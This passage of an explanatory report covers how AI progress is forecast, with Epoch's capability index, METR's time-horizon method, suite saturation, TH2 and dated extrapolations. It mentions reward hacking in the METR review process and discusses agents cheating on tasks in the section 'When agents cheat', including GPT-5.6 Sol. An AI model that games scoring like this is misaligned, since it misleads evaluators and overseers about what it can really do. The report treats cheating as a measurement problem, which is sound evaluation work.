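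Perfect scores cause a different problem. Under the formula, no finite capability produces exactly 100%, so a method that works in log-odds has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. The choice of replacement matters because 99% and 99.9% are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 91%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this kind of choice affects the current index.

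### How far to trust the date

The logistic shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well, so existing scores give little reason to prefer either shape. The choice still changes the forecast. For the benchmark in the example, a straight line with the same slope at the halfway point reaches 95% in 10 months instead of 16, and 100% a month later.

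For a new and very hard benchmark, even the halfway point is uncertain. If the best model scores 2%, the projected time to reach 95% is about three years with an α of 4 and about a year and a half with an α of 8. It is impossible to tell which α is right from scores that are all near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, dates based on those estimates will tend to be too late.

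A single capability score also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. Someone forecasting a coding benchmark from the overall index would put the wrong model ahead, and the five-point swing equals about four months of progress. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted. They suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may sometimes work better.

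This applies to RE-Bench, which is not one of the 38 benchmarks. A forecaster would also have to assume a ceiling for RE-Bench before using the formula. The common scale is therefore most useful here as a check on how fast models in general are improving.

### Tasks that don't exist yet

All of these methods predict when an existing benchmark will reach its ceiling. In the formula, D comes from models' scores, so a benchmark's difficulty is unknown until models have attempted it. Forecasters also can't assume that the next benchmark will be about as hard as the last. In Ho and colleagues' data, benchmark difficulty rises over time along with model capabilities, presumably because designers aim for tasks that current models fail.

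Lifland and Jurkovic used their saturation date only as a starting point and separately estimated how long it would take to get from there to an automated programmer.

The ECI can continue after any one benchmark saturates, because Epoch AI can add harder ones. On the current trend, scores would reach 190 in mid-2028. But a score of 190 has a concrete meaning only in terms of the benchmarks used to test such a model, and many of those probably don't exist yet. To forecast performance on an unwritten task, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models' scores, such as how long the task would take a person.

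## Measuring a model's time horizon in human hours

Before any model attempts a task, researchers can measure how long it takes people. METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing people on each task, running the model several times on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. Most doubts about the result concern the human times or the shape of the curve.

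### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR says that it generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and that it asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

The contractors have the right skills but lack context. Kwa and colleagues define context as knowledge that experienced employees rely on but that most outside experts don't have and the instructions don't supply. For example, the maintainer of a software package may recognise a bug because a similar one turned up last year. The maintainer also knows which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work all this out while being timed, which helps explain why contractors were much slower than METR's own maintainers on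 the same problems.

The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For three attempts, this means multiplying the times together and taking the cube root. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits these times because they differ by multiples. With it, an attempt that takes twice as long as usual cancels out one that takes half as long.

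Failed attempts don't count toward a task's human time. Kwa and colleagues used 558 attempts at tasks from HCAST, the collection of software tasks that makes up most of METR's suite, and only 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) gives an extreme example. A task that takes people from one to 10 hours could get about the same human time as one that takes from one to 100 hours, presumably because few people would finish the very long attempts.

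For some tasks METR has no usable human time, because nobody attempted or completed them. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help, or METR uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Drew Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. The share is much higher among tasks rated at eight hours or more, where METR had measured times for only five of 31. In the previous suite, it had measured times for six of 14.

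Some of the estimates are plainly wrong. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of abstractapplic's task and 10 hours for the hard version. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, replied to abstractapplic that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create. METR had already spent more than $150,000.

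In a research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR estimated the size of these errors. About 80% of individual contractors' times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, as far as he could tell from the data, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging over several people reduces the error. Barry's figures imply that the geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.65. But if a researcher estimates eight hours for a task that nobody has finished, the true figure could easily be anywhere from two to 32 hours.

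### Running the model

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six or eight times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Each run passes or fails. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark.

Staff then check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people look for others, and several reviewers decide which runs to re-score. Staff also check whether the agent's token budget was large enough to finish the task. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

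The software used to run the evaluation can affect a model's measured time horizon. In January 2026, METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR compared the two on its older tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about either model's horizon.

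Repeated runs of an agent on the same task add less information than independent trials would. If every run were independent, with the pass probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Running an agent 100 times on one two-hour task would therefore reveal a lot about that task but little about other two-hour tasks. To measure a horizon more precisely, METR mostly needs more tasks.

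### Fitting the curve

The formula METR uses is:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. As in the previous section, σ is the logistic function. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes that expression by as much as going from eight hours to 16.

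This is almost the same formula that Ho and colleagues used to put benchmarks on a common scale, with log₂ h in place of the model's capability and log₂ t in place of the difficulty.

For each model separately, a computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. The search doesn't use release dates.

METR groups similar tasks into families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so 16 crossword tasks are not 16 independent tests. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each of the 16 crosswords would count as a quarter of a task, and the whole family as four tasks. The weighting makes little difference, since METR found that dropping it changed horizons by less than 10%.

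### A worked example

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which is enough to work out a typical slope. For a success rate of 80%, the expression inside σ has to equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. A task a fifth as long as the 50% horizon is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, doublings shorter. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.6. (METR's research note uses natural logarithms, which would turn the same slope into about 0.86.)

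Suppose a model with this slope has a 50% horizon of two hours. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2), or 23%. A 15-minute task is three doublings shorter, which gives σ(0.6 × 3), or 86%. The table compares this model with one that has the same 50% horizon but twice the slope.

| Human time | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
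| 15 minutes | 86% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 8% |

Both models have a 50% horizon of two hours, but they would be useful for different things. The model with the steeper curve is much safer to leave unsupervised on half-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 54 minutes, while the other model's is 24. The model with the shallower curve is nearly three times as likely to complete an eight-hour task, which may be more useful to someone who can check the result and try again.

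For the model with a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of only about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What the confidence interval covers

A model's horizon depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. METR estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which builds artificial task suites out of the real one. The program draws 79 times from TH1.1's 79 task families at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve to the result to get a horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

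METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The upper end was 21 hours on the older suite, which had fewer long tasks. The intervals widen again for newer models that pass most of the newer suite.

The interval shows how much the horizon might change with a new sample of similar tasks. It can make METR's ranking of models look less certain than it is, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that suit agents, every model's horizon will be too long, but the order may still be right. However, the interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or the formula.

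A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon by hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five environments in TH1.1 are all public. Opus 4.6 repaired the network with scrambled embeddings in every run, compared with half of the runs for Opus 4.5, and its success rate at fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions was 100%, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5.

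Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, because the model is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. The shorter horizon is well within the published confidence interval.

### The regularisation error and the shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty for steep slopes. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

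The corrected curve still fits short tasks poorly, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the fitting method applies a penalty about 10 times as large as for a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance. The method reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which also changes the estimate for long tasks.

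Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR notes in its January 2026 list of limitations that a model's 80% horizon can also fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. This happens because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately.

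To see how much the curve's shape matters, Barry tried 11 alternatives. Some allow for occasional careless failures on easy tasks, and others assume almost nothing about the shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than the published estimates.

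Barry then tested each method by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting how models would do on it. Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. Barry's figures imply that a shared slope would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about eight hours and 20 minutes, and raise its 80% horizon from an hour and 10 minutes to just over an hour and a half. The 50% horizon would then be about five times the 80% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues originally found, instead of 10 times. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better, on 11 of 12 measures. These results are a fairly good reason to think the 12-hour figure is too high.

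Researchers disagree more about 80% horizons. Moss (2026) says in the full title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are "an order of magnitude off", a much larger error than any of Barry's alternatives would imply. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Forecasters should put more weight on the 50% figures, even though an agent that fails half the time is less useful in practice.

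### How errors in the human times affect horizons

Random errors in the human times tend to make the longest horizons too long. The tasks with the highest listed times are likely to include some of the worst overestimates, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. An agent that solves a task listed at 20 hours may therefore have done only 10 hours' worth of work.

As a simple check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. A more ambitious method, SIMEX, adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. Three other curves gave between six hours and 49 minutes and seven hours and 51 minutes after the same correction, so the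 choice of curve matters much less once the errors are removed. But the size of the correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, probably because errors on different tasks partly cancel. An error in the same direction on every task is more serious. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual contractors usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

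ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed human attempts, and this adjustment raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Successful attempts alone underestimate how long the tasks take humans, so an agent that completes them should be assigned a longer horizon. This correction goes in the opposite direction from Barry's, and it isn't clear whether the published horizons of the strongest models are too long or too short overall.

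Doubling times are much more reliable. They changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, a model with a published horizon of one hour would really have a horizon of 30 minutes, and one with a published horizon of four hours would have a horizon of two hours. The second horizon would still be two doublings longer than the first, so the doubling time would be the same.

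The doubling time would be wrong if the errors differed between long and short tasks. ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the published trend suggests. Testing this would take more data from METR.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

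METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 models on TH1.1's 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, called a spline, that can be steep in some places and flat in others but can never go down:

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

Each model has its own capability α, but all models share β and f. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

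They also fitted a fuller version based on item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. It gives every task its own difficulty, so two 10-minute tasks can differ in how hard they are, and it accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs. Both versions predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than METR's formula with a shared slope did, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, and the three methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

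The flat stretch may help explain why the estimated horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR introduced TH1.1. If four-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small change in the success rate can greatly change the task length at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time.

METR's chart still seems to be a good record of how capable models were relative to one another in the GPT-4 period, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian's capability scores, which are not in units of time, match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996).

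The finding matters more for forecasts, because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Cotra gives a reason to expect it to level off again. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents could divide up and coordinate the work, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply after a small gain in capability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

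The time a task takes humans also predicts its difficulty for AI better in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks overall, but they cite earlier METR work in which the relationship was weak for questions about videos.

### Inferring human time from model results

Timing people is slow and expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from models' results. They combined METR's original 170 tasks with tasks from four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, and fitted:

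P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability and b is a task's difficulty. Each task has a slope, a, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The fit uses only passes and failures, so b has no natural unit. To convert b into hours, Liu and colleagues compared it with the time people take on METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with b (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. A task one unit harder than a typical one-hour task should therefore take a person about two hours and 16 minutes.

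BRIDGE checked its predictions against human times that the conversion had not used, from two benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, people had sorted the problems into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. BRIDGE's predictions matched these ranges much better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the problem descriptions. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, 92% of the predictions were between half and double the time the first human solver had taken. The correlation was only moderate, though (R² = 0.45), so BRIDGE predicted a puzzle's rough length better than it predicted which of two puzzles would take longer.

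Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original figure of seven. This partly supports METR's trend, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and human times to set its scale. The estimated horizon lengths differ more. BRIDGE puts the best model's horizon at roughly two hours, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 170 tasks was nearly five. As in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the growth rate is more certain than the horizon lengths themselves.

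BRIDGE could make it much cheaper to compare existing benchmarks, but it will underestimate the human time for jobs that are tedious for people and easy for models, such as searching thousands of files for one error. It also provides little information about tasks that no model has solved. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench test because the results can show only that they are hard, not how hard. These tasks matter most for forecasting, and someone still has to time people on them or estimate how long people would take.

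## Recognising a task suite that has become too easy, and replacing it

Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. That was enough in January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. By May, the strongest models were passing most of the long tasks, and METR warned readers not to rely on horizons above 16 hours.

### Why the upper bound disappears

To find a model's 50% horizon, researchers need to see the model fail. If it passes even the longest tasks, its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or far longer.

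Suppose the five hardest tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours, and an agent attempts each one once. With the typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives the chance of two possible results:

| True 50% horizon | Chance of passing all five | Chance of failing exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3% | 16% |
| 32 hours | 11% | 31% |
| 64 hours | 27% | 40% |
| 128 hours | 47% | 38% |
| 256 hours | 65% | 29% |
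| 512 hours | 78% | 20% |

An agent that passes all five tasks probably has a horizon well above 16 hours, but the result sets no upper limit, because a longer horizon always makes five passes more likely. If the agent fails one task, the best estimate is about 79 hours, and extremely long horizons become less plausible. The upper limit is still loose, because an agent with a 512-hour horizon would fail exactly one task a fifth of the time.

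METR's formula still produces a time horizon when a suite has become too easy, because even a strong model fails some shorter tasks and the formula extends the curve from those results. But a horizon beyond the longest tasks depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

The bootstrap has a similar problem. Any given task family is missing from about 37% of the suites that METR resamples from TH1.1. If nearly all of a model's failures on long tasks come from just three families, about 5% of the resampled suites contain none of them. Only the highest 2.5% of the horizon estimates lie above the confidence interval, so its upper end would come from suites like these, in which the model hardly ever fails a long task.

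### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. Correcting the regularisation mistake in March reduced the estimate to about 12 hours. The table compares the result with other TH1.1 estimates. The first four are from January, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
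|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 (using 16 hours) |

Cotra looked at the individual tasks behind the Opus 4.6 estimate. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

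The 10 tasks that Opus 4.6 solved only sometimes could still help rank models, because a stronger model could solve them more consistently. It is harder to say how many hours such an improvement represents, because METR had timed humans on only a few of the long tasks.

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", along with its warning about longer horizons. The model's interval lies entirely inside that of Opus 4.6. The suite had no more long tasks than before, so the narrower interval does not show that the suite had become more precise.

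Forecasters should treat the Mythos Preview figure as a lower bound, or what statisticians call a censored observation. Entering it as exactly 16 hours would imply that the record had risen by only 0.4 doublings since Opus 4.6, so the trend would seem to slow just as the suite ran out of hard tasks.

The 80% horizon can stay within a suite's range for longer than the 50% horizon. If the curve has a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 hours has a 50% horizon of about 80 hours. But the 80% figure depends heavily on how the curve accounts for occasional failures on easy tasks, so switching to it would introduce a different measurement problem.

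### When agents cheat

Cheating can make the range of estimates much wider. Researchers can count a run in which the agent cheated as a failure, count it as a pass, or leave it out. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated these runs. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

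Suppose that, in the five-task example, an agent honestly passes three of the 16-hour tasks and cheats on the other two. If researchers count both cheating runs as failures, the best estimate of the agent's horizon is about 26 hours. If they count those runs as passes or leave them out, the agent has a perfect record, which puts no upper bound on its horizon.

Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure may underestimate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a pass gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, leaving these runs out removes many of the failures needed to estimate the horizon. For a forecast of what agents can reliably do, the lower estimate is the safer starting point, but the forecaster should report the higher one too.

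The best solution is to repair the task and run it again. This takes time, and the agent may find another flaw.

### Signs of a saturated suite

Several signs can show that a suite is running out of useful tasks:

- **Few tasks are longer than the best model's horizon.** TH1.1 had only five of at least 16 hours, and none much longer than 30.
- **The best model solves most of the longest tasks at least once.** This leaves few clear failures to limit the estimate.
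- **The interval stretches upwards.** For Opus 4.6, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate was only 2.3 times the lower end.
- **Small changes to the analysis matter more for new models than for old ones.** Barry's research note, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), gives the regularisation mistake as an example, since correcting it had a smaller effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models.
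- **A few tasks or disputed runs decide the result.** Examples are the public tasks for Opus 4.6 and the cheating runs for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A basic plot would show the model's success rate on each task against how long the task takes a human. Readers could then see whether the model really fails half the time near its stated horizon, or whether the suite has hardly any tasks of about that length.

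A forecaster can check the first sign before a new model comes out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, so the record had to double about 1.6 times to reach 16 hours. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates imply that the record would reach 16 hours between mid-April and late June 2026. METR issued its warning on 8 May, within that range.

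The chart may also be slow to show saturation because METR doesn't test every strong model. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without published horizons. METR cites limited capacity, so a missing estimate doesn't mean the suite couldn't measure the model.

### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

METR had already expanded its suite once, from the original TH1 to TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The other 102 tasks stayed the same and make up less than half of the new suite. The added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks after the original study. METR generally removed or changed tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or agents could easily cheat.

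METR then retested 14 of its 33 models. It skipped models that were no longer available, would have needed a very different scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The expansion narrowed the intervals for strong models such as Opus 4.5, but it also changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time with TH1 | Doubling time with TH1.1 |
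|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (keeping the old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell while newer models' horizons rose. The horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from two hours and 18 minutes on TH1 to three hours and 34 minutes on TH1.1. It was about four doublings longer than that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1, and almost six doublings longer on TH1.1. The models were released 21 months apart, so these two models alone give a doubling time of 5.2 months on TH1 and 3.6 months on TH1.1.

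The switch from Vivaria to Inspect explains little of the increase. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Its horizon on the old tasks in Vivaria had been 94 minutes, so most of its increase came from the change in tasks.

METR says the new doubling time for models since 2023 is within TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It adds that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites overlap substantially, so a shift of this size is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

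When METR changed the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that analysis tested errors in the human times, not a change of tasks. A forecaster who joins results from two suites should therefore check that several models have scores on both, because otherwise a change in the tasks can look like a change in AI progress.

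### Ways to raise the ceiling

The most direct remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. At the rate Binksmith and colleagues used for RE-Bench, about $1,500 for eight hours, one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $7,500. In the HCAST data, about half of the human attempts succeeded. If that held for longer tasks and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, timing four successful attempts would cost nearly $60,000 per task. Thirty such tasks would cost about $1.8 million, not including the cost of writing and testing them.

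The new tasks might also soon become too easy. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model's horizon quadruples in just over seven months. A suite whose longest tasks are now four times that horizon could fail to cover it by then, and its measurements would become imprecise earlier. In March, Cotra wrote that METR might struggle to create similar software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true horizons.

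Estimating how long tasks take humans is much cheaper than measuring it, but a consistent error in the estimates for the longest tasks would distort the trend. Suppose researchers measure a doubling time of 3.6 months over a year in which the best models move from short tasks with measured times to long tasks with estimated ones. If the estimates are twice the true times, one of the year's 3.3 doublings comes from this error, and the true doubling time is about five months. Measuring human times for even a few of the long tasks would help detect such an error.

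Researchers can also make a suite harder by raising its pass mark. Binksmith and colleagues think a person could score between 1.5 and 1.8 on RE-Bench's tasks in a week, so raising the pass mark to that range would turn its eight-hour tasks into roughly 40-hour ones. This wouldn't work for every task, since one has an estimated maximum score of only 1.25. Someone would also have to confirm that people can reach these scores in a week.

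Choosing a pass mark for a large project can be difficult. Cotra mentions that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. These projects would count as failures under a strict pass mark and as successes under a loose one. A partial score would keep more information, but researchers would have to decide how much each missing feature matters. If people grade the work, they also need time to examine it and a way to settle disagreements.

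Researchers can also combine results from several suites into a capability index, as Epoch AI does. Suppose two models score 97% and 99% on an easy suite of 100 tasks. The difference is about as large as the random error, so the suite barely separates them. On a harder suite of 100 tasks, the same difference in log-odds could produce scores of 30% and 57%, a gap about four times the random error. Combining suites works only if some models have informative scores on both. The combined score isn't in hours, but researchers can convert it to hours if they know the human times for enough tasks.

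### TH2

TH2, which METR introduced on 20 November 2026, uses several of these remedies. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended work and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's human times are estimates.

Faisal, citing *The Information*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, this is about 3.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.6. At that doubling time, a model released about six months after Opus 4.6 would reach 40 hours, so the two suites' results are broadly compatible. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different and TH1.1's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

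TH2's doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between TH1.1's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. This supports continued rapid growth, but it isn't good evidence that growth has recently sped up. Some press reports described the new rate as slightly faster than the original chart's doubling time of four months, but the original chart's doubling time was seven months. Four months is close to TH1.1's result for models since 2023.

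Errors in the estimated times affect the models' horizons more than their ranking. If the tasks listed at 40 hours would take people only 20, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be half as long, but it would still have completed the same tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues report diagnostics and a second measure, the METR capability index (MCI), alongside the horizons. A capability index can still rank models when researchers are unsure how long the hardest tasks take people. To forecast AI R&D, though, researchers still have to link a higher score to particular kinds of work. Models did worse on TH2's few judgement-heavy tasks, so a week-long horizon on software tasks may not apply to a researcher's whole week.

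## Extrapolating the time horizon to a date

TH2 puts the best models' horizon at about a working week. To estimate when it will reach a working month, forecasters usually assume that it will keep doubling at a steady rate. The date depends on which models they include in the trend and on whether the doubling rate stays steady.

### The calculation

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster takes the record-setting models and fits a line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates:

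log₂ h = a + bt

Here h is the horizon in hours and t is the release date in months. The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b. To get a date, the forecaster puts the chosen task length in place of h and solves for t. There is also a shortcut that starts from a single known horizon, h₀. The wait for a longer horizon, H, is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(H / h₀)

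Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, and 7 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table shows how long each would take from April 2026 at several published doubling times.

| Doubling time | Based on | Wait for a working month | Date | Wait for a working year |
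|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (2.9 months) | TH1.1, models since 2024 | 10 months | February 2027 | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | TH2 | 12 months | April 2027 | 25 months |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 15 months | July 2027 | 30 months |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | TH1.1, models since 2019 | 22 months | February 2028 | 45 months |
| 7 months | The original 2025 study | 24 months | April 2028 | 49 months |

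Extrapolating the original study's trend gives a time horizon of one working month in 2030. Every date in the table is earlier, even the one that uses the study's own doubling time, because horizons have since grown faster than that trend.

The shortcut relies heavily on one model's measurement. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the lower figure gives a date in the autumn of 2027, and the upper one gives November 2026. A fitted line is steadier because it uses every model. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it, fitted a line to the TH1.1 horizons of leading models since 2023 and got a doubling time of 129 days and a date of September 2027. That is two or three months later than the shortcut gives at the same rate, because the fitted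 line put the horizon at only about 11 hours in April 2026.

Errors in the human times matter less for the date than for the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months it would move the date by about five months, whether the target horizon is a month or a year. But the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target.

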